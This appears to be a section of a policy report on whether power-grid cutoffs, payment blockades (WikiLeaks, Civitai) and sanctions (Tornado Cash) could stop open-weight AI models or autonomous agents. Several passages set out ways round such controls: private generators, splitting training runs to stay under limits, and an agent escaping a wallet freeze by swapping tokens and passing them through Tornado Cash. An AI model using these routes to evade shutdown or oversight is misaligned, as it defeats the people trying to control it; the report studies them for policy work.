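In most of the United States, divided authority between federal and state regulators has made forced cuts harder to arrange. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., wanted to let large customers connect without bringing new power supplies if they agreed to cut their use before an emergency. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected the plan on 9 October 2026. It found that the plan would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large customers,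 according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

FERC approved a registry of customers that use 50 megawatts or more at one site. PJM will know from the registry where they are, but it still can't cut their power before that of homes and hospitals, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC commissioner David Rosner thinks data centres without critical functions should lose power first in an emergency, but says the states have to make that rule.

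PJM has since proposed services that customers could choose in return for a faster connection. *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, compares this proposal with filings by five other regional grid operators. Texas also has an older paid programme, which ERCOT (2026) describes in slides.

| Rule | Who it covers | Warning | What the customer has to do |
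|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, forced cut | New customers on high-voltage lines | None set | Lose power while ERCOT is cutting customers off |
| Texas, backup order | New sites above 75 MW with large generators | "Reasonable notice" | Run the generators or reduce use |
| Texas, paid service under the 2025 law | Volunteers of at least 75 MW | At least 24 hours | Reduce use for the whole emergency |
| Texas, older paid programme | Volunteers | 10 or 30 minutes | Reduce use before forced cuts begin |
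| Hydro-Québec | Miners with at least 50 kW | 2 hours | Fall to 5% of recent peak, up to 300 hours a year |
| PJM (proposed) | Customers who choose the service | 5 minutes | Reduce use; a first failure brings a 120-day suspension, and a second ends the service |
| Southwest Power Pool, central US (proposed) | Customers who choose the service | Depends on the local price | Fall to zero when power costs more than $25 a megawatt-hour |

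In most of these arrangements, the customer accepts interruptions in return for payment, cheaper power or an earlier connection. A company that expected the authorities to use interruptions against its AI models could choose ordinary service instead, if it was willing to wait longer and pay more.

### Generators that keep the computers on

Cutting a data centre off from the grid may not stop any of its computers, because its backup generators can take over. The backup order in Texas lets a site run its generators instead of reducing its computing. Both responses help the grid equally, because the site stops drawing power from it, but only reducing computing stops any AI.

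If a utility disconnects a 100-megawatt site that has enough generators for its full load, the grid gets back 100 megawatts, but the computers keep running. The usual minimum stock of fuel lasts about 12 hours, or longer if lorries bring more. A government that wanted the computers off would also have to block the deliveries or send somebody to shut down the generators.

American policy currently encourages owners to use their generators. In October 2026, during unusual heat, the Department of Energy let PJM call on backup generators as a last resort before declaring the highest level of grid emergency. According to T&D World, the administration estimated that more than 35 gigawatts of backup generation was unused across the country. That is more than a third of the record demand on the Texas grid, but nobody has published a breakdown by owner, so it is unclear how much belongs to data centres.

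A power plant on the site weakens the cutoff further, because it can run for as long as it has fuel. Engineers call such a plant *behind the meter*, since its electricity reaches the computers without passing through the utility's meter. PJM has proposed letting a customer subtract at most 50 megawatts of such generation from its grid use, with exemptions for existing contracts. This limit would affect what the customer pays for and how much supply PJM plans, but it would not stop anyone from running a plant.

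Regulators have some influence over a site that uses both its own power plant and the grid, as the order for the Texas wind farm shows, but much less over one that needs nothing from the grid. New York's grid operator has proposed a class of service for large customers that withdraw no power. Disconnecting such a customer would not cut its power, although the authorities might be able to cut off its gas. Frequent forced power cuts could give more owners a reason to build their own plants.

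### Hospitals and banks in the same buildings

A utility can cut the power to a building, but not to one program running inside it. Many data centres rent space or computing time to hundreds of customers, so the same building may run an AI model, a hospital's patient records, a bank's payment system and a government office's website. The utility's meter measures only the building's total electricity use. PJM's registry will record each site's location, source of supply and planned growth, but not what its computers do.

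The forced cut in Texas has no exemption for data centres that hospitals or banks depend on. Well-prepared customers keep a second copy of their systems in another data centre, so they might hardly notice if one data centre went down. A company that hosts AI models can protect itself the same way, by sending its customers' requests to another site. To stop the models, the authorities would have to cut off all the company's sites at once, which could also shut down a hospital's second copy.

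The largest AI sites are probably the easiest to cut off without harming others, because a company that builds one to train its own models may have few outside customers there. Open-weight models are more likely to run in general cloud data centres, alongside other customers' workloads.

Operators could reduce the harm from disconnection by deciding in advance which work can stop. Training a model can usually wait a few hours, while access to hospital records can't. Google has agreed with American utilities to postpone some of its data centres' work at critical times, cutting demand by up to a gigawatt. But in these agreements the company chooses what to stop, and an AI company under a shutdown order might prefer to keep its best model running and stop something else.

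### How much open-weight use these rules could reach

Rules for data centres can stop an open-weight model only if the model runs in one. The largest open-weight models are too big to run on home computers, so most of their use happens on servers. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that publishing a model's weights is therefore different from spreading its abilities widely. Running a model for many users still takes specialised chips, which usually sit in centralised clusters and cost more than most people can afford. The researchers see access to these chips as a point where governments can intervene.

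The share of open-weight use that runs in data centres is much harder to estimate, because nobody can count offline use at home. If a million people ran models on 60-watt laptops for two hours a day, at 20 tokens a second, they would generate 144 billion tokens a day. Running at the same time, the laptops would draw 60 megawatts, less than one site at the Texas threshold. A data centre drawing 60 megawatts around the clock would use twelve times as much energy, and its chips would probably generate more tokens per unit of energy. Home use would therefore have to be very common to match even a few large sites.

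Much hosted AI use could still escape rules that start at 75 megawatts. A server with eight data-centre chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts and can hold a compressed version of GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model. A company could run a hundred of these servers in rented space on little more than a megawatt. The forced cut in Texas has no minimum size, but it applies only to customers that take power directly from transmission lines. At other sites, the utility would have no special plan for disconnection and might not know that anyone there ran AI.

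Kryś and colleagues think there could be no single place left to intervene if volunteers learn to run large models across many separate machines. In such a *peer-to-peer* network, the machines coordinate directly, without a central server, and can keep working when some drop out. Startups have already trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips spread over several continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models did worse on tests than others of similar size, and when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, no training network was fully decentralised.

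Splitting a training run between data centres could also help a company avoid a size limit. The largest runs in 2025 used well over 100 megawatts, far above the Texas threshold. But developers can already split a run between distant sites, and newer methods reduce the communication between them by up to a factor of 500. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could divide a run among several cloud companies to stay below legal limits on computing. This would probably also work for a limit in megawatts, although each site would still need its share of the power.

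### Using grid connections for AI safety

Some people who work on AI safety want governments to use their control over electricity to make dangerous AI easier to detect and interrupt. Under one proposal, a company requesting a very large grid connection would have to disclose whether it plans to train or run advanced models at the site, who its main customers are, and how staff could shut the site down. Independent auditors would check the answers. Companies that refused might wait longer for power or lose protection from power interruptions.

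In an emergency, the government could order a specific site disconnected from the grid. A security or AI safety agency, not the grid operator, would have to certify that the site was plausibly enabling serious harm. The order would have a time limit and be reviewed later. The case for this power is strongest when an AI system is itself the threat. Such a system might corrupt the software meant to stop it, but it would find it harder to take over breakers, fuel supplies and the people who run them. Planning for these obstacles might also slow it down and give people more time to notice.

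The proposal's advocates admit that it would work badly against AI that is cheap, widely distributed, foreign or hidden. Most copies of an open-weight model fit this description. The advocates also accept that companies could use private generators or split work between sites, that power cuts could disrupt essential services, and that a government could misuse the disclosures for surveillance or to favour certain firms. Energy regulators might not have the expertise or the legal authority to take part.

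Using the existing rules to stop a dangerous AI model would raise serious legal problems because regulators wrote them to keep the electricity supply reliable. ERCOT's emergency powers under the Texas law depend on a shortage of electricity, so ERCOT could not use them against a dangerous model when there is enough power. FERC rejected PJM's plan for data centres even though PJM was concerned about a shortage. A rule that singled out AI for reasons unrelated to electricity would probably face stronger objections. The AI Kill Switch Act would not solve this problem because it does not cover the power supply.

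Some companies contest even rules that are clearly about reliability. When Texas approved its ride-through standards, Coleman, an industry representative, threatened to sue if ERCOT's requirements substantially affected her group's members, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. She said ERCOT lacks the expertise to set requirements for gas export terminals or chip factories. R. Floyd Walker, an official at the state's utility commission, replied that regulating a data centre's equipment is different from regulating the data centre, just as rules for home wiring don't regulate homeowners. This argument wouldn't cover a rule about which AI models a data centre may run.

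Governments sometimes attach other conditions to electricity. Hydro-Québec treats cryptocurrency mining differently from other computing, and Governor Abbott's audit examined effects on local communities as well as the projects in the queue. A legislature could therefore give a safety agency the power to have a data centre disconnected. The agency would still need to know which sites ran the model and keep them from running on their own generators.

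## Card companies against WikiLeaks and Civitai

Card companies and payment processors can cut off a business's payments in a day, without touching its electricity or internet connection. They did this in 2010 to WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, and in 2025 to Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models. Civitai's case is directly relevant to open-weight AI because people download models from the site and run them on their own computers.

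### How a card payment works

Suppose a woman buys a $10 membership on a website. The website sends her card details to its *payment processor*, a company such as Stripe that connects online shops to the card system. The processor passes the request to the website's bank, which has agreed to accept card payments on its behalf. That bank forwards the request over a *card network*, usually Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued her card. Her bank checks her account and sends back an approval or refusal along the same route within a second or two. A day or more later, her bank pays the website's bank, which credits the website after deducting fees.

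Any of these companies can stop the payment, but the effect on the website depends on which one refuses. If the customer's bank refuses, the website loses one sale. If the processor refuses, the website loses all its card income until it finds another, which can be quick. In 2024 Stripe dropped WishTender, a wish-list site popular with dominatrixes, apparently because it had added "fetish services" to its list of banned businesses. WishTender announced that it had lost Stripe and named its new provider in the same message, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*.

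If Visa or Mastercard refuses to serve a merchant, changing processors doesn't help, because every processor and bank that handles the network's cards has to follow its rules. WikiLeaks lost access to both networks within days.

### The blockade of WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks began publishing about 250,000 US diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. Amazon soon removed the site from its servers, reportedly under pressure from American politicians, and PayPal stopped processing donations a couple of days later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks ditched by MasterCard, Visa. Who's next?* (2010). Visa and Mastercard followed on 7 December. Western Union and Bank of America also refused to handle donations.

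FutureFive Australia's *Banking blockade stumps WikiLeaks* (2011) reported that Mastercard cited its rule against customers who engage in or facilitate illegal acts. Visa said it was suspending payments while it investigated. A PayPal executive first said that the State Department had called WikiLeaks' activities illegal, then explained that PayPal had only seen a letter the department had sent to WikiLeaks.

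No American authority is known to have ordered the companies to act. In January 2011 the US Treasury declined a congressman's request to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list, because it lacked evidence that the group met the criteria. EFF and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, in *Beat the Financial Blockade*, blame unofficial government pressure. Politicians did press the companies in public, but nobody has shown how much this influenced each one. American prosecutors first charged Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, in 2018, more than seven years after the cutoff.

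#### How much money WikiLeaks lost

Assange said in October 2011 that the blockade had cut off 95% of donations and cost WikiLeaks up to €50 million, according to Finextra's *WikiLeaks ceases publishing to fight financial blockade as funds dwindle*. The percentage roughly matches WikiLeaks' own figures, in which donations fell from about €100,000 a month in 2010 to between €6,000 and €7,000 a month in 2011.

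The €50 million figure is much harder to believe. At the 2010 rate of donations, WikiLeaks would have lost about €1 million by then. A loss of €50 million would have required donations of nearly €5 million a month. Nine months later, WikiLeaks put its loss at a little over €16 million, even though that estimate covered a longer period.

The Wau Holland Foundation, a German charity that collected money for WikiLeaks, took in nearly $900,000 through PayPal in 2010 and another $960,000 in bank transfers, according to Truthout's *Without Credit Card Donations, WikiLeaks Facing Funding Crisis*. Donors could still use bank transfers, which made up just over half of these donations, after the blockade began. The Christian Science Monitor's *Secrets are safe as WikiLeaks, starved of funds, halts operations* adds that the website still listed half a dozen ways to give, including by post. Many people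 probably stopped donating when the easiest way to give stopped working, and others may have lost interest as news coverage moved to other stories.

#### The Icelandic court case and Bitcoin

In July 2011 DataCell, a company that processed donations for WikiLeaks, reopened card payments through Valitor, an Icelandic payment company. Valitor stopped processing the payments almost at once. It said DataCell had not disclosed that they would include donations to WikiLeaks, according to International Business Times' *WikiLeaks loses Icelandic financial lifeline*.

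DataCell sued, and in July 2012 a court in Reykjavik ordered Valitor to reopen the payment route or pay a daily fine. Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the order in April 2013, by which time the route had been closed for 21 months. In 2019 a court awarded damages of about 1.2 billion kronur, or roughly $10 million, to DataCell and a WikiLeaks publishing company. The courts treated the refusal as a breach of contract, so the case didn't establish a general right to card payments.

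In the meantime, WikiLeaks found other ways to receive donations. In June 2011 it began accepting Bitcoin, which has no company in the middle that could refuse a transfer. Six months earlier, Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, had asked WikiLeaks not to use it because he feared the attention would destroy the young project. Few donors owned bitcoins in 2011, and most people needed a bank to buy them. In July 2012 WikiLeaks also began accepting donations through the French card system Carte Bleue. It claimed that Visa and Mastercard's contracts barred them from cutting off Carte Bleue merchants directly, but urged supporters to donate quickly in case the two companies tried.

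#### Whether publication stopped

Assange suspended publishing on 24 October 2011 and said that WikiLeaks needed $3.5 million to operate for another year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Wikilieaks says financial 'blockade' could put it out of business*. WikiLeaks published its next collection, on companies that sell surveillance equipment, on 1 December, and began releasing emails from the private intelligence firm Stratfor in February 2012.

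The announced halt lasted about five weeks, though the shortage of money probably slowed the group's work for much longer. The cables stayed online throughout. Volunteers had copied the site to more than a thousand other addresses in December 2010, and the card companies could do nothing about those copies.

### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai, founded in 2022, lets people upload and download models that generate images. Many of these are *LoRAs*, small add-on files that adapt a larger image model to draw a particular style, object or person. Users can run them on their own computers or pay in Buzz, a site currency, to generate images on Civitai's servers.

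404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* says its reporters had repeatedly shown that people used the site to make sexual images of others without their consent. OctoML, one of Civitai's cloud providers, ended its contract with the company in December 2023 after reports of images that could count as child sexual abuse material.

Most of what is known about the payment companies' demands comes from Civitai. In a post about its long search for a new processor, Civitai (2025) says it received an ultimatum in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. In April it banned depictions of incest and some extreme fetishes, but its processor still left on 22 May, a day earlier than announced. According to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), some payment companies consider AI image sites high-risk, especially if they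 allow sexual content, even when it is legal and moderated.

That same day, Civitai said it was removing every model and image that depicted a real person, including nonsexual ones. According to Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), it had to do this within the week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. Unlike Civitai, Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* attributes the processor's cutoff to the site's problem with nonconsensual content. Both explanations may be right, since the companies objected to sexual content in general and the new condition covered all real people.

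### How Civitai took payment afterwards

Civitai sold annual memberships and large packs of Buzz in the last days before the cutoff, and said it had enough money to last for months. It expected card payments to return in June, but relied through the summer on gift cards, cryptocurrency and a service through which people buy cryptocurrency from one another. The number of users buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September.

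In October 2025 Civitai launched Civitai Green, a separate site without sexual content where users could pay by card through Stripe. It also stopped people from using the free Buzz they earned on either site to generate sexual images. Civitai promised that its main site would not change. By April 2026, however, the main address, civitai.com, had become the site without sexual content and everything else had moved to civitai.red, largely because of pressure from payment companies, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*.

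The new site probably depends on cryptocurrency. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* says that civitai.red accepts nothing else, but Sogni competes for Civitai's users. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which copies Civitai's own announcements, mentions both cryptocurrency deposits and card payments by members but doesn't specify which site accepts which.

Civitai was still releasing new features every week in November 2026. For models listed on both of its sites, the split changed the page and the ways to pay, but the files were the same on both. An uploader can write a separate description for each site, and Civitai checks the civitai.com version for sexual content.

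### What happened to the downloaded models

Removing a model from Civitai had no effect on existing copies. People re-uploaded many of the deleted models to Hugging Face, and someone built an archive site that links to the new copies. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a reporter used that site and a list compiled by the researchers Wagner and Cetinic to find thousands of models of real people. Hugging Face bans sexual content made to harass people or made without their consent, but a model that can draw a celebrity doesn't necessarily break that rule.

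404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that payment pressure then led Tensor.Art, a similar site, to "temporarily" restrict AI models of celebrities and pornographic AI models in July 2025. Each restriction made the files harder for newcomers to find. Civitai's enforcement was incomplete. In early 2026 the site still had requests for deepfakes (fake images of real people) and responses to them, according to an MIT Technology Review article cited by Biometric Update.

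The effect of a payment cutoff depends on who still has to pay whom.

| Activity | Payment it needs | What happened after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Generating images on Civitai's servers | Users buy Buzz | The number of buyers fell by more than half |
| Hosting model files | Civitai pays its bills from sales | Civitai deleted models to win back card payments |
| Making models for income | Civitai pays creators a share of its revenue | Civitai warned that the payments would probably shrink |
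| Running a downloaded model at home | The owner's electricity bill | Nothing |

The same pressure would probably work on companies that sell access to a large open-weight language model such as GLM-5.2, which few people can run at home. If card companies refused to serve anyone who offered GLM-5.2, most hosts would probably drop it within days and keep selling other models. Hosts that accept cryptocurrency could keep offering it, with fewer customers, as civitai.red seems to have done.

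### Arguments over the payment companies' power

WikiLeaks' main complaint was that the blockade was "outside of any accountable, public process" (TheBlaze, 2011). A business that loses its payment processor may get no warning or explanation, whereas a company accused of a crime gets a trial. EFF argues that payment companies are poorly placed to judge the consequences of silencing someone. A handful of them can decide what lawful material people may publish online.

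Payment restrictions have repeatedly hurt lawful users since Civitai's cutoff. *Adult Manga Publisher FAKKU Addresses Payment Processor Issues, Investigates Additional Payment Options* (Tai, 2026) reports that a longtime processor closed FAKKU's account without warning a few weeks before Christmas, according to the publisher. FAKKU blamed new AI compliance systems and a misunderstanding of manga. *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (Amber V, 2026) reports that in September 2026, artists on the Japanese subscription site faced suspensions over fictional work, some of it years old, and that the site openly blamed payment processors.

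Kickstarter, where people fund creative projects in advance, shows how little control a website may have. In May 2026 it suspended a comic that had already raised $10,592 from 198 backers because Stripe objected to its content (Bleeding Cool's *Kickstarter Starts Suspending Crowdfunders Over Content, Blames Stripe*). Kickstarter soon apologised and restored its old rules, but Stripe can still freeze campaigns. Kickstarter's chief operating officer, Sean Leow, said that banks and other financial institutions shape Stripe's rules (Fandom Pulse's *Kickstarter Reversed Its Content Policy, But Stripe Still Controls the Money*).

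The main arguments for payment cutoffs are that they are fast and narrow. The card networks acted nine days after WikiLeaks published the first cables, and Civitai agreed to remove its models of real people within a week. Neither cutoff interrupted anyone's electricity or the internet connections of hospitals and banks. The women whose faces appeared in nonconsensual images had little other help that worked as fast, since years of press reports had not persuaded Civitai to remove every model of a real person.

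Payment companies also have legal reasons to be careful. In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that Visa must face claims that it profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub and related sites, as McGrady (2026) reports in *Court*. The ruling doesn't establish that Visa did anything wrong. A company that risks a lawsuit by serving an illegal business but loses only some fees by refusing a lawful one will tend to refuse too many lawful businesses.

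A hearing before each cutoff would protect lawful users but make the process much slower. A quick cutoff followed by a prompt appeal might keep most of the speed and the protection, although Iceland's courts took far too long to be a model.

### The fair-banking order

President Trump addressed part of this problem on 7 August 2025 with Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025). The order accuses financial institutions of restricting customers because of their political or religious beliefs or their "lawful business activities", a practice critics call *debanking*.

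The order directs regulators to stop considering *reputation risk*, the danger that a customer will bring a bank bad publicity. It also directs them to act against institutions that refused to serve people because of their beliefs, according to Cahill's *New Executive Order Targets Political Discrimination in Financial Services* (2025). Nelson and Moran (2025), in *Executive Order Briefing*, add that agencies had to review past cases, have affected customers reinstated and produce a strategy within 180 days, by early February 2026.

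Sidley's *President Trump Signs “Fair Banking” Executive Order* (2025) notes that regulators were already dropping reputation risk before the order and that senators had introduced two bills. Trump's first administration had issued a fair-access rule in its last weeks, but the Biden administration put it on hold. The new order covers more institutions than that rule did, according to Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025).

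In October 2025, two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a rule to keep their examiners from using reputation risk. In December, the Comptroller's office reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to several lawful industries, including adult entertainment.

The suspensions at Kickstarter and pixivFANBOX came after these events. The order works through the agencies that supervise banks and credit unions, and Visa, Mastercard and Stripe are not ordinary banks. It can affect them indirectly, through the banks that handle merchants' accounts, but a processor can still refuse service by citing its own rules or a legal risk. The order also has little force over payment disputes in Japan.

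The order would complicate using payments against AI. Offering an open-weight model is legal in the United States, so a bank that dropped a host because officials disliked the model would invite the complaint the order was written to address. The government could avoid this by outlawing the model or putting its host on the sanctions list, because the law would then require banks to refuse service.

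## Sanctions on Tornado Cash, software that runs without an operator

In August 2022 the United States Treasury put Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, on its sanctions list. Card companies could cut off Civitai because it is a company with a bank account, but Tornado Cash had neither a bank account nor an owner. Use of the program fell by nearly three-quarters, but it kept running.

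### How the program hides money

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain that thousands of independent computers store and update. Ethereum has its own currency, ether, and holds small programs called *smart contracts*, which run whenever someone sends them a transaction.

Anyone can look up every Ethereum payment and the addresses on both sides of it, so a stranger who learns which address is yours can see what you spend. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett explains how Tornado Cash prevents this. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, to a smart contract called a *pool* and gets a secret code, which the user later gives the pool to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. Everyone in that pool deposits the same amount, so an observer can't match withdrawals to deposits by size. If 1,000 people have each made one deposit, a given withdrawal has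 a one in 1,000 chance of belonging to any particular one of them.

The new address also needs ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, and sending it some could reveal its owner. Third parties called *relayers* pay the fee instead and deduct it, plus their own charge, from the withdrawal.

At first the developers could change the pools' code. In 2020 they gave up that power in a procedure that more than 1,100 people joined, and since then nobody has been able to alter or remove the pools. People still controlled other parts of the service, including its website and the register of relayers.

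### The sanctions and the firms that obeyed

The U.S. Treasury (2022) announced the sanctions on 8 August. It claimed that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. The three thefts it listed add up to about $559 million, or 8% of the $7 billion. American prosecutors later alleged that the program had concealed over $1 billion in stolen money. The $7 billion therefore probably includes a lot of lawful money.

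The order barred Americans, and anyone in the United States, from dealing with the program. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, froze about $75,000 of it at the listed addresses. GitHub took down the code, then restored it in September after the Treasury said that people could still publish and study it. Infura and Alchemy, which connect many wallets to Ethereum, refused requests involving the listed addresses. The program's main websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions with it.

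The order also affected lawful users. One of the six people who sued the Treasury had used Tornado Cash so that Russian hackers could not trace his donation to Ukraine's war effort. Another had started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his home address. Americans with money in a pool needed a licence to withdraw it legally, although the pool would have paid anyone with a valid code. Willett points out that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw theirs.

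### How far use fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured the effect of the sanctions from Ethereum's public record. It compared weekly activity in Tornado Cash's four main ether pools before and after the announcement, using data from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
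|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | about 160 | −63% |

Deposits and withdrawals together fell by 72% and stayed low through the end of the data. The price of TORN, a token whose holders vote on the parts of Tornado Cash that can still change, dropped by 60% within days.

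The amount of money in the pools recovered much better. After an initial rush of withdrawals, the pools for 0.1, 1 and 10 ether held more on average than before the sanctions. The 100-ether pool, which held most of the money, averaged about 4,300 ether less, so the four pools together held roughly 2,000 ether less than before. This comparison overstates the recovery, because the earlier average includes early 2020, when the pools were new and small. The 100-ether pool, which recovered least, is also the one that someone hiding a very large sum needs.

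The 72% fall does not measure how many people obeyed the sanctions, because the sanctions mainly bind Americans and the researchers couldn't see users' nationalities. They also had no similar, unsanctioned service for comparison, so the general slump in cryptocurrency in 2022 may explain part of the fall.

### Why refusals only slowed it down

Public blockchains are meant to be *censorship resistant*, which Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) defines as having unhampered access. In practice, a few companies decide which transactions are included. *Builders* choose transactions and assemble them into blocks. A *proposer*, picked at random each turn, selects one of these blocks, and other computers check it and add it to the record.

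For the first year of the sanctions, most large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. On 17 August 2023, a district court ruled that the sanctions were lawful, and by the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped. From then until early December, Titan Builder, which had made 10.6% of blocks since February, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that went through the 12 largest builders.

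One willing builder was enough to keep the program usable. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and a transaction that one builder leaves out can go into the next block from another. The average wait is roughly:

**wait in seconds = 12 ÷ share of blocks from willing builders**

If 10.6% of blocks were open to a transaction, it would wait just under two minutes on average, and at 1% it would wait 20 minutes. An Ethereum payment is stopped only if every builder refuses it, along with every proposer able to build a block alone, whereas one refusal stops a card payment.

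Brownworth and colleagues still call the system fragile, because Titan could also have stopped processing Tornado Cash transactions, leaving the program dependent on much smaller builders.

The two largest proposers, which together accounted for 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions, while some others never did. Blocks with these transactions paid 15% to 23% less in priority fees, which users offer for faster processing. The researchers conclude that the companies accepting them acted on principle. The figures are also consistent with indifference, or with a sincere belief that the sanctions didn't apply to these companies, a possibility the researchers allow for.

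### The courts and the developers

On 26 November 2024 an appeal court overturned the district court's ruling. American sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Willett, writing for the court, held that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody can own the pools because nobody can change them or keep others out. *A Whirlwind of Change*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, notes that the court did not decide whether the Treasury could have sanctioned Tornado Cash as an organisation.

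The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, after 31 months. The Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, kept one of the founders, Roman Semenov, on the list (OFAC, 2025).

Prosecutors charged the developers separately from the sanctions. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025 a jury in Manhattan convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on whether he had conspired to launder money or to evade sanctions. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him that October on the two undecided charges, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October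 retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. By then Storm had asked the judge to acquit him of the charge on which he was convicted.

The sanctions charge accuses Storm of continuing to operate Tornado Cash after August 2022. Since nobody could operate the pools, the charge presumably concerns the parts of the service that people still controlled. The pools will keep accepting deposits whatever happens to Storm. Prosecuting the developer of an open-weight model would likewise leave existing copies running, though it might discourage future releases.

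### AI agents with their own wallets

A cryptocurrency wallet consists of an address and a *private key*, a long secret number that authorises payments. Ethereum accepts payments authorised with the key, whether a person or a program used it. An agent running Qwen 3.8 27B on a home computer could therefore hold and spend money without a bank.

The agent could not itself live on the blockchain as Tornado Cash does. Ethereum measures computation in units called *gas* and limits how much fits in a block, which was 30 million units when Brownworth and colleagues wrote. Adding two numbers costs 3 units and multiplying them costs 5. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token:

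**27 billion × 8 = 216 billion units of gas, or 7,200 full blocks**

At 12 seconds a block, the whole network would need 24 hours to produce a single token. Ethereum has since raised its gas limit, but the calculation leaves out the gas needed to read the weights, which would far exceed the gas needed for the arithmetic. An agent can keep its money on the blockchain, but its model has to run on an ordinary computer that somebody owns and powers.

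### How agents pay

Some agents pay by card. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard each announced a scheme that lets a cardholder authorise an agent to shop within set limits. The agent gets a substitute for the card number, which the network can cancel without replacing the card. That September, OpenAI and Stripe began letting ChatGPT users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. These purchases depend on payment companies of the kind that cut off WikiLeaks.

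Other agents pay in *stablecoins*, tokens such as USDC whose issuers promise to keep them worth a dollar. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a system for such payments, x402, in May 2025. When an agent asks a website for data, the site replies with a price. The agent signs a payment with its private key. The site, or a company working for it, checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain, and the site sends the data.

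x402 payments can be well under a cent, which is impractical with cards because of their fixed fees. Sellers use x402 to charge for data, web pages and single requests to other AI models. Transaction counts are a poor guide to how much agents buy. For example, much of a surge in payments in October 2025 came from speculators buying a new coin called PING.

Stablecoin payments avoid the card networks, but companies can still refuse them at several points.

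| Step | Who can refuse | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning bank money into cryptocurrency, or back | The exchange | Earn and spend only in cryptocurrency, or trade with individuals |
| Holding a stablecoin | Its issuer, which can freeze an address | Hold ether, which has no issuer |
| Sending a payment to the blockchain | The company that connects the wallet | Use another company, or run the connecting software at home |
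| Getting the payment into a block | Builders and proposers | Wait for a willing one |
| Buying something | The seller | Find another seller |

Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest stablecoins, have the most direct control because they can freeze the tokens at a particular address. An agent can create a new address in a moment, but the transfer to it is public, so the issuer can freeze the tokens there too. The agent could escape by exchanging its stablecoins for ether through another smart contract before the freeze, then putting the ether through a Tornado Cash pool. It would then hold a currency whose price fluctuates and which fewer sellers accept.

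Freezing one address causes far less collateral damage than cutting off a payment network, but someone first has to identify the agent's address. Nothing on the blockchain marks an address as belonging to an AI system.

### Which AI uses depend on payment

An agent on a rented server has to keep paying rent. If a suitable graphics card costs 50 cents an hour, the agent needs $12 a day, which it has to earn or get from a person. Freezing its wallet would stop it once its prepaid rent ran out. If it had paid $1,000 in advance, that would take about 83 days, unless the server's owner agreed to switch it off sooner.

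The same agent would use about 29 cents of electricity a day on the 60-watt laptop from the earlier estimates, at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. It could keep using free email accounts and public websites, and would need its wallet only to buy things such as data, advertising or a person's labour. Neither a person asking a local model for advice nor a drone in flight depends on a payment that a company could block.

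For agents that need to buy things, the seller is probably harder to avoid than the stablecoin issuer. A company that rents out servers has staff, premises and a bank account, so a government can order it to turn away an agent whatever currency the agent offers. The strict identity checks that Barnett and colleagues propose for cloud providers would work this way. The checks would also require every human customer to prove who they are, and an agent with a cooperative owner could still rent a server in the owner's name.

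## Proposals to shut down the internet or electronics worldwide

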